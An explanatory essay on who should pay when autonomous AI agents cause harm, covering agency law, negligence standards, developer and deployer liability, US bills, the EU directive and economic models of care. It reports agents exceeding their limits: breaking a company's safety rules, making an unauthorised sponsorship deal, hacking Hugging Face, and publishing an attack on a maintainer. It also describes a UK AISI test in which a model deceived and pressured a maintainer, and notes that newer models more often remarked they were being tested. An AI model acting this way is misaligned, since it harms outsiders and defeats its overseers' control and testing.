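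Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, also wants people to be held responsible for what agents do, but he rejects comparing agents to people. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Ferguson promised at a Reuters event on 25 September to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of control, audit trails later showed that it was following instructions.

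Ferguson's view may help victims less than Lior's does. A firm that uses an ordinary tool carefully generally owes nothing when the tool fails. Agents also don't always follow instructions. Brinsa points out that PocketOS's coding agent broke explicit safety rules the company had given it. A firm in a similar position could claim that it never gave the order. California's AB 316 stops a firm from blaming the AI's autonomy, but a victim there still has to prove negligence or some other basis for liability. By contrast, the bus company in *Limpus* had to pay even though it had forbidden the driver's conduct.

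Ferguson's remarks are not law, and he has been cautious about blaming the makers of general-purpose tools. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He thought a provider should be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* (Milwaukee Sun, October 2026) reports that the agency now plans to seek information and testimony from executives at leading AI developers. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* notes that consumer protection law covers what autonomous agents do, but criminal hacking laws may not reach as far.

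### A false accusation to the debtor's employer

Suppose the lender tells its agent to collect $2,400 from a nurse. She doesn't reply, so the agent finds out where she works and emails the hospital, falsely claiming that she got the loan by fraud. The hospital suspends her for a month, and she loses $5,000 in pay. Her claim would be for defamation, a false statement to someone else that damages a person's reputation.

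If a clerk had sent the email to get the debt paid, sending it would fall within the scope of employment, even if the lender had told its clerks never to contact employers. If the clerk had sent it to settle a private grudge, a court could call it a frolic, meaning an act outside that scope, and the nurse might be able to sue only the clerk.

Lior argues that an AI agent can never leave the scope of employment, because it exists only to serve people's purposes and its principal controls its tasks. Ramakrishnan gives an example that is hard to reconcile with this, in which a user sends an agent to buy party supplies and it starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds them. He thinks it would stretch the law too far to put that fraud within the scope of the agent's employment. But the frolic rule, which spares employers liability when an employee goes off on private business,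 makes sense for people because the victim can still sue the employee. The victim can't sue software, which is a good reason for a court to make whoever sent it out bear the loss.

The nurse's case is easier. Ramakrishnan accepts that a fraud closely related to the agent's task might plausibly fall within the scope, and this email was part of collecting the debt. If the sender was a collection agency working for other lenders, she might also have a claim under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a federal law that bars most contact with a debtor's employer.

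### Yao's three categories

In *Acting with AI*, a Stanford paper from June, Yao (2026) proposes starting from the log of what the user and the agent did, then sorting the harmful step into one of three categories. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains joint action by how people's plans fit together.

| Category | Who decides | Closest existing rule | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
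| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues an aim that no person gave it | Frolic | The developer, under strict product liability |
| Pure tool use | The person controls each step | Product defects and warnings | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Collaborative planning, type 1 | The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Independent contractor | The developer or deployer that failed to limit the agent, and sometimes the user |
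| Collaborative planning, type 2 | The person follows the AI's advice | Professional malpractice | The person, unless the system hid its uncertainty or sources |

A court would check whether a person set an overall goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful act, and whether the act was within the agent's permissions. It would also check whether the agent did something high-risk, such as an act that is irreversible or affects outsiders, without confirmation.

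In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The agent chose this way of pursuing his goal on its own, so Yao classifies the case as collaborative planning.

The email to the hospital would probably fall into the same category, because the log would show that the agent contacted the employer to pressure the nurse. Yao would then compare the agent to an independent contractor, so the user would not automatically pay. The developer or deployer that let the agent send such an accusation without asking anyone would be liable. If the log showed that the agent had given up on the debt and was only trying to ruin the nurse, Yao would call it drift, and the developer would pay.

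A lender that set up the agent and its permissions is the deployer, so in the more likely case it would pay under Yao's approach as well as under respondeat superior. A lender that only subscribes to a collection service could avoid liability. In a similar case from February 2026, an agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Yao treats this as a mixed case, in which the operator delegated lawful work, the agent drifted when it wrote the attack, and the developer or deployer may be liable for letting it publish without review.

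The contractor comparison is the weakest part of the argument. Courts ask whether the firm had the right to control the work, and the lender could have dictated every word the agent sent. Kolt warns that applying agency law naively would encourage operators to avoid liability by failing to control their AI. He would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

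Kolt draws on agency law without claiming that it applies directly to software. He takes two rules from the *Restatement*. Under the first, a principal is liable for torts the agent commits within the authority it was given. Under the second, a principal is liable for harm caused by its own negligence in choosing, training or supervising the agent. He suggests a rule similar to the second for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. He doubts that the usual limit of liability to foreseeable harm suits agents that behave so unpredictably.

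### By what standard is software careless?

Respondeat superior applies only if the worker committed a wrong, and Ramakrishnan's main objection is that courts often have no sensible way to decide whether software was negligent. He sees little difficulty with deliberate wrongs. An agent that hires a hitman is pursuing an end, and he thinks that is enough for intention whether or not the agent is conscious. But a model may produce a medical diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could follow, so it makes little sense to say that it weighed a risk badly.

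Some scholars would compare the model's error rate with that of careful people or other models. Ramakrishnan replies that this becomes circular once most doctors use the same model, because the model's own performance then becomes the standard for judging it. It is also unclear what to compare a general-purpose agent with. If an AI assistant running a smart home burns it down, no human job is a close match, and courts would have to decide whether to compare the assistant with models that have the same design, have the same computing power or do the same task.

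Judging negligence by error rates could also leave the nurse without compensation. If clerks make one false accusation in every 10,000 letters and the agent makes one in every 40,000, the agent is better than average, so it was not negligent by this standard. But a clerk with an excellent record who makes a reckless accusation has still committed a tort, and courts make the employer pay.

It seems better to ask whether the agent's act would have been careless if a person had done it. This test would not penalize a lender for switching to a safer agent. At 200,000 letters a year, the lender would pay for five false accusations, down from 20.

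The same approach partly answers the point about circularity. A court can ask what a competent radiologist should have seen on a scan, and under *T.J. Hooper* it can find a whole profession's habits inadequate. But the approach doesn't work for tasks that no person could do, such as comparing millions of records in a minute. For those, the victim would have to rely on the deployer's own negligence or on strict liability.

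Agency law's own standard is the care that agents normally show in similar circumstances, taking any special skills into account. Applied to AI, this standard would be higher for a specialist debt-collection agent than for a general-purpose one. Kolt worries that the higher standard would lead well-resourced developers such as OpenAI and Google to avoid building specialist agents and leave that work to companies that build less safe ones.

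Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard avoids judging the model's reasoning. It has four requirements:

- The agent describes any high-risk action and gets confirmation before taking it.
- The interface shows sources and uncertainty when someone may rely on the agent's advice.
- The agent regularly checks that its work still matches the user's goal.
- The developer or deployer keeps logs that nobody can secretly alter.

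A court could check the code, logs and interface for these features. If the logs were missing, it could draw an inference against the company that controlled them. A user who turned on an autonomous mode might share the blame, but Yao would not treat turning it on as permission to send false accusations about third parties.

These are sensible requirements, but they change the question from whether the agent behaved badly to whether the company designed it well. A lender's system could meet all four and still send the email because it wrongly classed it as routine. The nurse might get nothing, even though the lender would pay if a clerk had made the same mistake.

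Ramakrishnan would prefer to ask only about the company's conduct. He imagines a model that tells someone a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made the answer up, one might call it negligent. If it copied the answer from a bad database that its developer supplied, the model may have behaved reasonably, yet the developer may be just as much to blame. He also fears that judging the model's conduct would lead developers to favor whatever made their models look careful. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse suspicious requests when checking users' identities would prevent more misuse.

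These are good reasons not to let vicarious liability replace negligence, but weaker reasons not to use both, especially for a deployer like the lender, which has given an agent a particular job that a person used to do. Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability has one significant advantage, since it could get around the economic loss rule. If courts treated the agent's act as a person's, Hugging Face might recover the cost of its investigation. His own solution, a wider duty of care, would still require Hugging Face to prove negligence.

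### A worker that nobody can sue

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that nobody can sue an AI agent, because it has no legal personality. On a strict reading, it also cannot commit the tort that respondeat superior requires, so the company is not liable under that doctrine.

Courts have held an employer liable for a worker whom the victim could not sue. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Company* (1928), a man driving for his employer injured his wife. New York law did not let her sue her husband, but Benjamin Cardozo's court let her sue the company. The husband had at least done something wrong, though, and a court would have to go further to say that software had. Roman law went further by making masters liable for business deals made by the people they enslaved, who had no legal personality.

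Lior argues that the principal is primarily liable for what its agent does, rather than vicariously liable, and that the comparison with employment only explains why. This makes no difference to the nurse, but it could matter to the lender, because insurance may cover vicarious liability and exclude primary liability. An employer can also, in theory, recover its loss from a careless employee, whereas a company using an AI agent can only try to recover from its suppliers.

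Mukherjee and Chang suggest using the agent's behavior as evidence about the people behind it. They use the goals it pursued to judge intent, its predictions to judge foresight, and its safety design to judge care, then trace these back to the developer, the deployer and the user. In the nurse's case, a log showing that the agent expected the hospital to suspend her would be useful evidence, but she would still have to connect it to a decision by the lender or a supplier.

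The agent's lack of money is a smaller problem than it seems, because few clerks could pay large damages either. That is one reason the law makes employers pay for harm their employees cause at work. The problem becomes serious if a court calls the agent an independent contractor, because the injured person would then have to claim against something that has no assets and cannot be sued. Only a person or company can sensibly be an independent contractor. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, discusses a literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch books to publishers. It concludes that the agency is the author's legal agent and should take full responsibility for what its AI does.

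### *Mobley v. Workday*

An American court has already called a software vendor an "agent" in this sense. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's hiring software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer.

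Federal discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let Mobley's lawsuit against Workday go ahead because he had plausibly alleged that employers had handed the company the traditional job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. Lin refused to distinguish between decisions by software and decisions by people, writing that such a distinction would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally.

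The legal agent in this case is Workday, not its software. Respondeat superior makes an employer liable for its employee's wrongs, whereas this ruling exposes the agent to liability without deciding whether the employers must pay. Because the ruling interprets discrimination statutes, it also does not bind a court hearing a tort claim.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. That July she extended it to applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, an AI hiring product that Workday had bought. Neither preliminary ruling decided whether the tools discriminated.

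If the lender had hired a vendor to collect its debts and the vendor ran the agent, the nurse could use the same reasoning to argue that the vendor was the lender's legal agent. She could then sue the vendor over the email. To make the lender pay as well, she would have to show that it had the right to control how the vendor worked, or that it was careless in choosing or supervising the vendor.

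## The case for making the developer pay

Besides the lender and its vendor, the nurse could seek payment from the developer that trained the model. American law does not settle which of the three should pay. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying it is unclear whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

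### What the developer controls

Whether an agent will break into a server to finish a task depends largely on how its model was trained. If a model tends to work around access restrictions, every agent built on it will tend to do the same, and few of the firms building those agents could detect this. The developer can test for it once for all of them and correct it in one update. It can also learn from failures across all its customers. A hotel chain whose agent tries one odd login may dismiss it as a glitch, but a developer that sees the same thing at forty customers knows the model has a problem.

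Senator Josh Hawley made a blunter version of this argument at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He argued that if a company recklessly makes a product that crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

The other argument, made by the Future of Life Institute (2026), is that developers routinely use their business contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the model. Suppose a five-person software firm pays a developer $6,000 a year, and the firm's agent causes an outsider $400,000 of damage. If the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, the firm can recover at most $6,000 from the developer, even if bad training caused the accident. The contract may also require the firm to indemnify the developer,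 which means that if the outsider sues the developer as well, the firm has to repay whatever the developer loses.

The contract does not stop an outsider from suing the developer, and American courts have started to accept that AI software can be a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a child's suicide. But product liability helps outsiders less than it seems to, because a victim usually has to show that a safer design was available. Hyperdimensional notes that since the 1998 *Restatement* on product liability, American law on design defects has looked more like negligence than strict liability.

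### What the deployer controls

One firm can use a model to draft poems while another uses the same model to move money. Each deployer decides how to use the model and whether a person checks its work. The developer may see a customer's requests without knowing that they come from an ambulance dispatcher.

If developers paid for everything, a deployer would save money by skipping a checkpoint and leave the developer to pay for the resulting accidents. The developer would then have to design the model for its most careless customer, and careful customers would get an agent that refuses too much. A reader's comment on Hyperdimensional's essay describes the traditional defense of software sellers, which is that they only supplied the hiring software and the customer chose whom to hire.

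The deployer has the most control when it uses an open model, because the publisher can't control the copies. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on such a model and runs it in the cloud, and the agent harms another company. The deployer can switch that agent off, and perhaps the cloud provider can too.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor who later became a federal judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The loss should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost.

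Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined this in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). Under their test, a court decides only who was in the best position to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them and act on the result. Under the Hand formula, it has to work out whether a particular precaution was worth its cost. Their test suits AI agents, because a judge may not know which change to a model's training would have prevented a break-in but can still see who was able to look for one.

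| Safeguard | Who can usually add it most cheaply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model not to break into systems or deceive people | Developer | One change reaches every customer |
| Testing for dangerous abilities and habits | Developer | One set of tests serves every deployer |
| Spotting the same failure at many firms | Developer or cloud provider | A deployer sees only its own agents |
| Cautious default settings | Developer | Only the firms that need more have to change them |
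| Limiting logins, tools and spending | Deployer | It knows what the task requires |
| Human approval of payments, deletions and messages to strangers | Deployer | It knows which mistakes would be serious |
| Keeping a dangerous test off the internet | Whoever runs the test | It controls the network |

Suppose 10,000 firms each run an agent on the same model, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of breaking into an outsider's system and doing $500,000 of damage. The expected harm is $500 a year per firm and $5 million a year in total. The developer, unlike any single deployer, could halve the risk with $1 million of extra training, which would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm a year.

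Now suppose 9,000 of the firms don't need their agents to log in to outside systems. Turning off that permission costs each firm $20 and removes the risk. Together they would spend $180,000 to prevent $4.5 million of harm. The other 1,000 firms would still cause $500,000 of expected harm, but extra training would prevent only half of that, so it would no longer be worth $1 million. The deployers are then the cheapest cost avoiders, unless the developer can supply the agents with outside logins already turned off, which might cost it almost nothing.

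Calabresi and Douglas Melamed suggested in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) that when it is unclear who is best placed to prevent a harm, the loss should fall on whoever could most easily pay the right party to take precautions. That favors charging the developer, which already has a contract with each customer and can offer a discount to those who limit their agents' permissions. A small deployer, by contrast, has little hope of persuading a developer to retrain its model.

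### The UK AI Security Institute's test

OpenAI was both developer and deployer in the Hugging Face intrusion, so that case didn't require choosing which of the two should pay. The roles were separate in a British case. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. The model acted against a real software project and tried to deceive and pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), found that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

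Suppose the maintainer had spent $50,000 on cleaning up. The institute, which was both deployer and user, could have taken the most reliable precaution by running the test on a closed network with a copy of the project. It could also have required a person to approve any contact with the outside world.

When the institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model, when asked separately, often answered that attacking would be harmful. So a deployer's simplest precaution, adding a sentence to the instructions, would have had no effect, while cutting off internet access would have worked whatever the model was inclined to do.

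Only Anthropic could change that inclination. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, which suggests a developer can reduce the problem. But they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they believe the situation is real.

Under Calabresi's test, the institute should pay most of the $50,000, because a closed network was cheap and would almost certainly have prevented the harm. Anthropic's share should depend on what it knew about the model's behavior and whether it warned the institute. The public benefit of the tests doesn't excuse the institute, since it could have kept most of that benefit by running them on a closed network.

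### Splitting the loss

A court can make both the developer and the deployer pay. Suppose an outsider loses $1 million, and a jury finds the deployer 70 percent responsible and the developer 30 percent, but the deployer has only $100,000. If each company owes only its own share, the outsider gets $300,000 from the developer and $100,000 from the deployer, and never recovers the other $600,000.

Under joint and several liability, the outsider can collect the whole $1 million from the developer. The developer can then claim a "contribution" of $700,000 from the deployer but will recover only $100,000, so it pays $900,000 for an accident that was mostly the deployer's fault. Many American states have restricted the rule for this reason. But the rule protects the outsider, and it gives the developer a reason to check whether a customer could pay damages before selling it a powerful agent.

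Indemnities also move the loss between the companies, but by agreement. They work well when both sides understand the risk. A bank that insists on removing a safeguard could promise to cover the developer's losses, and a developer that is confident in its model could make the same promise to its customers. Cloud companies routinely indemnify customers for low-risk uses, according to Hyperdimensional's essay.

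The essay goes further and imagines AI systems negotiating a separate contract for each use. A developer might offer a florist generous terms and a hospital strict ones. The contracts could provide compensation for injured outsiders in return for protecting developers from tort claims. Another reader objected that outsiders are not parties to these contracts. A florist and a developer would have little reason to be generous to a stranger, so lawmakers would have to set the compensation. An outsider would do better if she could claim from either company and leave the two to divide the cost.

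### The bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress divide responsibility differently. None had become law by early December 2026, and any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Members of Congress circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), and they could seek damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

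Stanciuc reports that Trahan's draft would make developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, which is hard to do from outside the company. However, a developer could pay for accidents a customer was better placed to prevent. If the British test had injured the maintainer under such a law, Anthropic would have been the obvious target for a claim, even though the institute had enabled internet access. Fairness would then depend on whether the developer could recover part of the payment from the deployer.

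**The AI Agent Accountability Act.** Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a separate test for each role:

- An agent's operator is liable if it knows that the agent will recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
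- An agent's developer is liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

Under Hawley's plan, developers and operators could both face criminal and civil liability, and state attorneys general could bring cases alongside the federal government. Roll Call describes the plan as liability for "reckless" design and deployment, but the reported test for developers is closer to ordinary carelessness. Operators could escape liability much more easily, because an operator that never asked what its agent might do could claim that it did not know.

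This bill would help a company like Hugging Face the most. The existing Act already covers its repair costs, so the economic loss rule would not bar recovery of them. Hugging Face would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the hack. OpenAI knew its agents could hack, since it was measuring that ability, so the dispute would be about whether the way it isolated them was a reasonable safeguard.

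Press reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they had announced plans to do so. At the hearing, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers after an AI cyberattack, and holding both strictly liable when the attack causes serious injury or death.

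**The AI LEAD Act.** Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced this broader bill in September 2025. It is S. 2937, and a copy on congress.wiki from that December listed it as introduced in the Senate, the first step in the process. The text of the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* gives victims four ways to win against a developer:

- careless design
- careless instructions or warnings
- a broken express promise about the product
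- a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous

The last of these, strict liability, makes the developer pay even if it "exercised all possible care" and had no contract with the victim. A victim who claims careless design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

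Under the bill, a deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, and a use the developer intended is not misuse. A court must dismiss the deployer from the case, on request, if the developer is taking part, is subject to the court's jurisdiction and can pay, unless the deployer is liable for its own modification or misuse. If the developer cannot pay or is outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer is liable in its place and can try to recover the money later. The bill also bars contracts between developers and deployers that unreasonably limit liability.

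The rule protects a small shop that bought a faulty agent, but it is too lenient on a careless deployer. Suppose a travel company gives its booking agent unlimited spending power and no human checkpoint, as the developer's manual permits, and the agent buys 300 airline seats with a stranger's stored card. The travel company neither modified nor misused the agent, so a court would dismiss it from the case under the bill. The cardholder might still sue the company for negligence under state law, which the bill leaves in place where the two do not conflict.

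The bill counts financial injury as harm, so the economic loss rule would not block an individual's claim. A hacked company might have no claim, however, because section 301 lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as possible plaintiffs. The headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", and a Senate Judiciary Committee summary says the bill would allow lawsuits by "private actors". The sponsors could fix this mismatch by adding "companies" to section 301. A second problem is that design claims depend on the product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, and OpenAI never sold its prototype.

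The Act would cover any suit filed after it became law, whenever the harm occurred. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included similar claims against developers in a draft bill in March 2026, according to her office.

### A model bill for the states

The Future of Life Institute published two model bills in July 2026. The ARCH Act covers catastrophes, while the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) covers smaller harms as well. The second is a template for states and has no legal force until a legislature adopts it.

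The bill declares frontier AI models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers. A developer can avoid liability by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) and writing instructions for the model do not count as substantial alterations. Most deployers do nothing more than this, so they would not become manufacturers.

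If a defective model causes harm, its developer, distributor and deployer are jointly and severally liable to the extent that each one's conduct was a legal cause of the harm. The court then divides the loss according to each company's contribution to the harm, its part in the defect and its access to information about the model. Access to information will often increase the developer's share.

A contract that makes a deployer indemnify the developer for this liability would be void. The developer could still claim a contribution from a deployer that caused part of the harm, but it could not make a deployer pay for the developer's own mistakes.

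In deciding whether a model is defective, a court would consider, among other factors, whether a person could approve individual actions, or monitor the agent and intervene in time. A control that nobody could realistically use would not clear the developer. The developer would also have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could draw a conclusion against it if they were missing.

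This division of responsibility is better than the AI LEAD Act's because it keeps the careless deployer in the case. It still might not help Hugging Face, because the bill relies on each state's existing product liability law, which generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law.

### The EU's new directive

The European Union has gone further than the United States in making developers pay, but only for some victims. Its revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive.

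The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The developer of an agent is liable for defects without proof of fault, and so is the maker of a defective component, such as the model inside someone else's agent. When several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative. A firm that only uses an agent in its own business does not count as a manufacturer, but a firm that substantially modifies an agent and then supplies it to others does. The directive does not cover free open-source software released non-commercially.

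The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive eases this in several ways:

- If the victim has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
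- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. In most member states it can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. AI developers will probably rely heavily on this defense.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive does not cover property used exclusively for work, data used for professional purposes, or pure economic loss.

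Suppose a defective agent breaks into a photo-storage company in Lyon. The company spends €300,000 on investigators and rebuilt servers and can recover none of it under the directive. The agent also corrupts two customers' files. Marta pays €400 to restore her family pictures and can recover that from the agent's developer. Paul, a wedding photographer, pays the same amount to restore pictures he took for clients, but he cannot claim it because he used them for work.

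The company in Lyon would have to rely on national law. French law is fairly favorable to the company, since article 1240 of the Civil Code makes a person who causes damage through fault pay for it, and this can include purely financial damage. But the company would have to prove the fault.

A second proposed EU directive would have helped the company. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which businesses could have used as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases they would also have presumed that a company's proven fault caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It withdrew the proposal later that year, leaving only the directive that helps Marta.

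### What happened to medical implants

The best evidence against suing suppliers comes from medicine. In the 1980s an American company called Vitek made jaw implants coated with DuPont Teflon. The implants broke down in patients' bodies, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990 facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, though each implant contained only a few cents' worth of its material. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent an estimated $40 million on them. Silicone breast implants led to similar suits, and several large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

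In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared American patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after the suits. The other devices show roughly what would have happened to implants if nobody had sued the suppliers. After 1990, patenting in implants fell by about 36 percent relative to the other devices. The suppliers' own inventions in polymers did not fall significantly.

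The damage therefore fell on the suppliers' customers. An AI developer facing similar suits might keep improving its models but stop selling them to hospitals or to small firms it could not check. Congress responded to the implant problem in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets most suppliers of implant materials leave a lawsuit early. The AI LEAD Act instead lets most deployers leave and keeps the developer in.

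The comparison has limits. Implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business, so it lost little by leaving the market, whereas selling models is the main business of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. DuPont also had little say in how Vitek designed its implants, while a model's developer shapes what an agent does. On Calabresi's test, a model developer is therefore often a good defendant, though DuPont was a poor one. A drop in patents is also not always a loss, since some of the missing implants may have been as dangerous as Vitek's.

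The study is strong evidence against making a supplier pay for its customers' design choices, but much weaker evidence against making a developer pay for its own model's tendencies. A contribution rule can treat the two differently if courts can tell which caused the harm.

### Would developers take over their customers' work?

Kahn warns that AI companies might move into their customers' businesses. To test this, suppose a travel start-up pays $200,000 a year to use a developer's model. The start-up's agents cause outsiders $300,000 of expected harm a year, and a $50,000 checkpoint would cut that to $30,000. If only the developer is liable, the start-up has no financial reason to buy the checkpoint, and the developer loses money on the contract.

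The developer could raise its price, require the checkpoint as a condition of sale or end the contract. It could also open its own travel service and run the checkpoint itself. That would leave customers with fewer companies to choose from, and the developer would have learned about the market from the start-up it replaced.

Kahn's worry is still a prediction, and developers already have other reasons to compete with their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents, and they also sell models to rival coding companies. A developer would usually spend less by requiring the checkpoint than by building a travel company, provided it can verify that the start-up is using the checkpoint. Also making the start-up liable for its share would reduce the problem further, because the start-up would have its own reason to pay the $50,000.

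## How each rule would change spending on human checkpoints

Economists have a simple model that predicts how much a firm like the travel start-up will spend on a checkpoint. Shavell (1980) used it in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* to compare the two main rules, and it applies directly to deciding how many of an agent's actions a person should check.

### Care and activity level

A firm spends x on care, which here means human review. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident costs outsiders L. The total cost to society is x + p(x)L, and the best amount of care, x*, minimizes this total.

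A strictly liable firm pays for its care and for every accident, so its bill is also x + p(x)L, and it chooses x*. Under negligence, the court sets a standard of due care, ideally at x* (the Hand formula is a rough way of finding it), and a firm that meets the standard owes nothing. The firm has no reason to spend more than x*. If it spends less, it pays for accidents as well as care, which comes to at least x* + p(x*)L, the smallest possible total. Meeting the standard costs only x*, so the firm meets it.

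Strict liability and negligence produce the same care when courts set the standard of care correctly. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, credits this result to work that John Prather Brown published in 1973. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm, but under negligence it also has to determine the right level of care and how much care the firm took.

In 1980, Shavell added the activity level to the analysis, which here means how often a firm uses its agent. Each use costs society x* in care and p(x*)L in expected harm. A strictly liable firm pays both, so it stops when another use is worth less to it than that total. A careful firm under a negligence rule pays only x*, so it uses the agent too much. In Shavell's taxi example, drivers who take due care owe nothing to the pedestrians they still hit, so fares leave out the cost of those injuries and people take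 too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares would rise and demand would fall.

In theory, a court could include the number of trips in its standard of care. Shavell thought courts avoid this because they would have to decide how many miles a person should drive, or how much an industry should produce.

### A booking agent that takes 100,000 actions a month

Suppose a travel company's agent takes 100,000 actions a month that affect outsiders, such as payments, cancellations and messages to hotels. Fifty of them do harm, such as charging a stranger's card or cancelling someone else's room. Together these mistakes cost outsiders $100,000 and the company $10,000 in staff time and lost business. A reviewer who costs $60 an hour needs two minutes to check an action properly, so each proper check costs $2. The company can rank actions by risk and check the riskiest first.

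| Actions reviewed | Cost of review | Harm prevented | Outsiders' remaining loss | Company's remaining loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | $100,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| Riskiest 5% | $10,000 | 60% | $40,000 | $4,000 | $54,000 |
| Riskiest 20% | $40,000 | 75% | $25,000 | $2,500 | $67,500 |
| All | $200,000 | 80% | $20,000 | $2,000 | $222,000 |

The best choice is to review the riskiest 5 percent. Raising that to 20 percent would cost another $30,000 and prevent only $16,500 of harm. Reviewing everything would cost society about twice as much as reviewing nothing.

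The company considers only its own costs, which depend on the liability rule. The next table assumes a court would interpret due care as requiring human checkpoints for the riskiest 5 percent of the agent's actions.

| Actions reviewed | Company's bill with no liability | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Riskiest 5% | $14,000 | $14,000 | $54,000 |
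| Riskiest 20% | $42,500 | $42,500 | $67,500 |
| All | $202,000 | $202,000 | $222,000 |

With no liability, the company reviews nothing, because the checkpoint costs $10,000 and saves it only $6,000. Under negligence or strict liability, it reviews the riskiest 5 percent. Under both rules, $40,000 of harm still gets past the reviewers each month. The outsiders bear that loss under negligence, and the company pays for it under strict liability.

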